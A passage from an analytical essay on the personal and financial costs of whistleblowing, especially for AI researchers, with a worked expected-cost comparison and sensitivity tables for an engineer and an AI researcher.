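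Most of these studies also concern fraud or other misconduct rather than dissent over strategy. An engineer who says a project is moving too fast is not accusing anyone of a crime, so managers may be less hostile. But the engineer also has less legal protection and no prospect of an award.

### Speaking before or after leaving

No study compares what happened to people who spoke out while employed, after resigning or after being dismissed. Current employees risk their salary, unvested shares and access to the work, but may keep all three if the employer tolerates their dissent. Someone who resigns first gives up all three. Former employees can speak more freely, but the company may still control something they own, as OpenAI did with Kokotajlo's vested equity.

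Dismissed employees have the least to lose, although Wigand still depended on his former employer for medical insurance. They are also the easiest to discredit. OpenAI's accusation against the three researchers it dismissed in 2026 could worry another employer even if it is wrong.

Four of the 26 whistleblowers in the drug-fraud interviews had never worked for the company they accused. None of the four changed jobs or reported the career, money or family problems that the insiders described. Most of the harm to insiders seems to have come from their employer's power over them, not from the lawsuit itself.

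### An illustrative calculation

A rough calculation can show which circumstances matter most. The expected financial cost of speaking while employed is:

chance of dismissal × (pay lost while out of work + lower pay afterwards + equity lost + legal costs)

Suppose a mid-career engineer has a speciality that only one company needs, and an AI researcher has $4 million in unvested equity and several job offers. Both face a 20% chance of dismissal. This is lower than the 37% in the False Claims Act lawsuits, which involved unusually bitter disputes, but probably too high for a routine objection. If dismissed, the engineer is out of work for two years and then has to leave the speciality for a job that pays 30% less. The researcher, if dismissed, finds a job within three months, and the new employer replaces three-quarters of the lost equity. The pay and equity figures are invented round numbers,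 and the calculation ignores tax, interest and any award.

| | Engineer with one possible employer | AI researcher with several offers |
|---|---|---|
| Annual pay, excluding equity | $150,000 | $500,000 |
| Pay lost while out of work | $300,000 | $125,000 |
| Lower pay afterwards | $675,000 over 15 years | None |
| Equity lost and not replaced | None | $1,000,000 |
| Legal costs | $50,000 | $50,000 |
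| Total loss if dismissed | $1,025,000 | $1,175,000 |
| Expected cost at a 20% chance | $205,000 | $235,000 |

The two totals are close, but they respond to different assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Engineer's expected cost | Researcher's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dismissal is 37% | $379,000 | $435,000 |
| Time out of work doubles | $265,000 | $260,000 |
| Legal costs double | $215,000 | $245,000 |
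| Next job pays as much as the old one | $70,000 | $235,000 |
| New employer replaces all the equity | $205,000 | $35,000 |
| New employer replaces none of the equity | $205,000 | $835,000 |

The chance of dismissal affects both people in the same proportion. Otherwise, the result depends mainly on whether another employer will make up for what they lost. Legal costs worry many whistleblowers but hardly change the result.

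The researcher has less of an advantage if they object to the whole race to build more powerful AI, because jobs at other AI developers are then less appealing. If they instead take a nonprofit job at $200,000 a year, lose all their equity and would otherwise have stayed in the industry for five more years, being dismissed would cost them about $5.7 million, and the expected cost is $1.1 million. Resigning in protest would make nearly all of that loss certain.

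The same financial loss also hurts some people more than others. Losing $1 million could cost the engineer a house and a pension, while a researcher who has already sold some shares might live much as before. Kokotajlo had no such cushion when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which put most of his family's wealth at risk.
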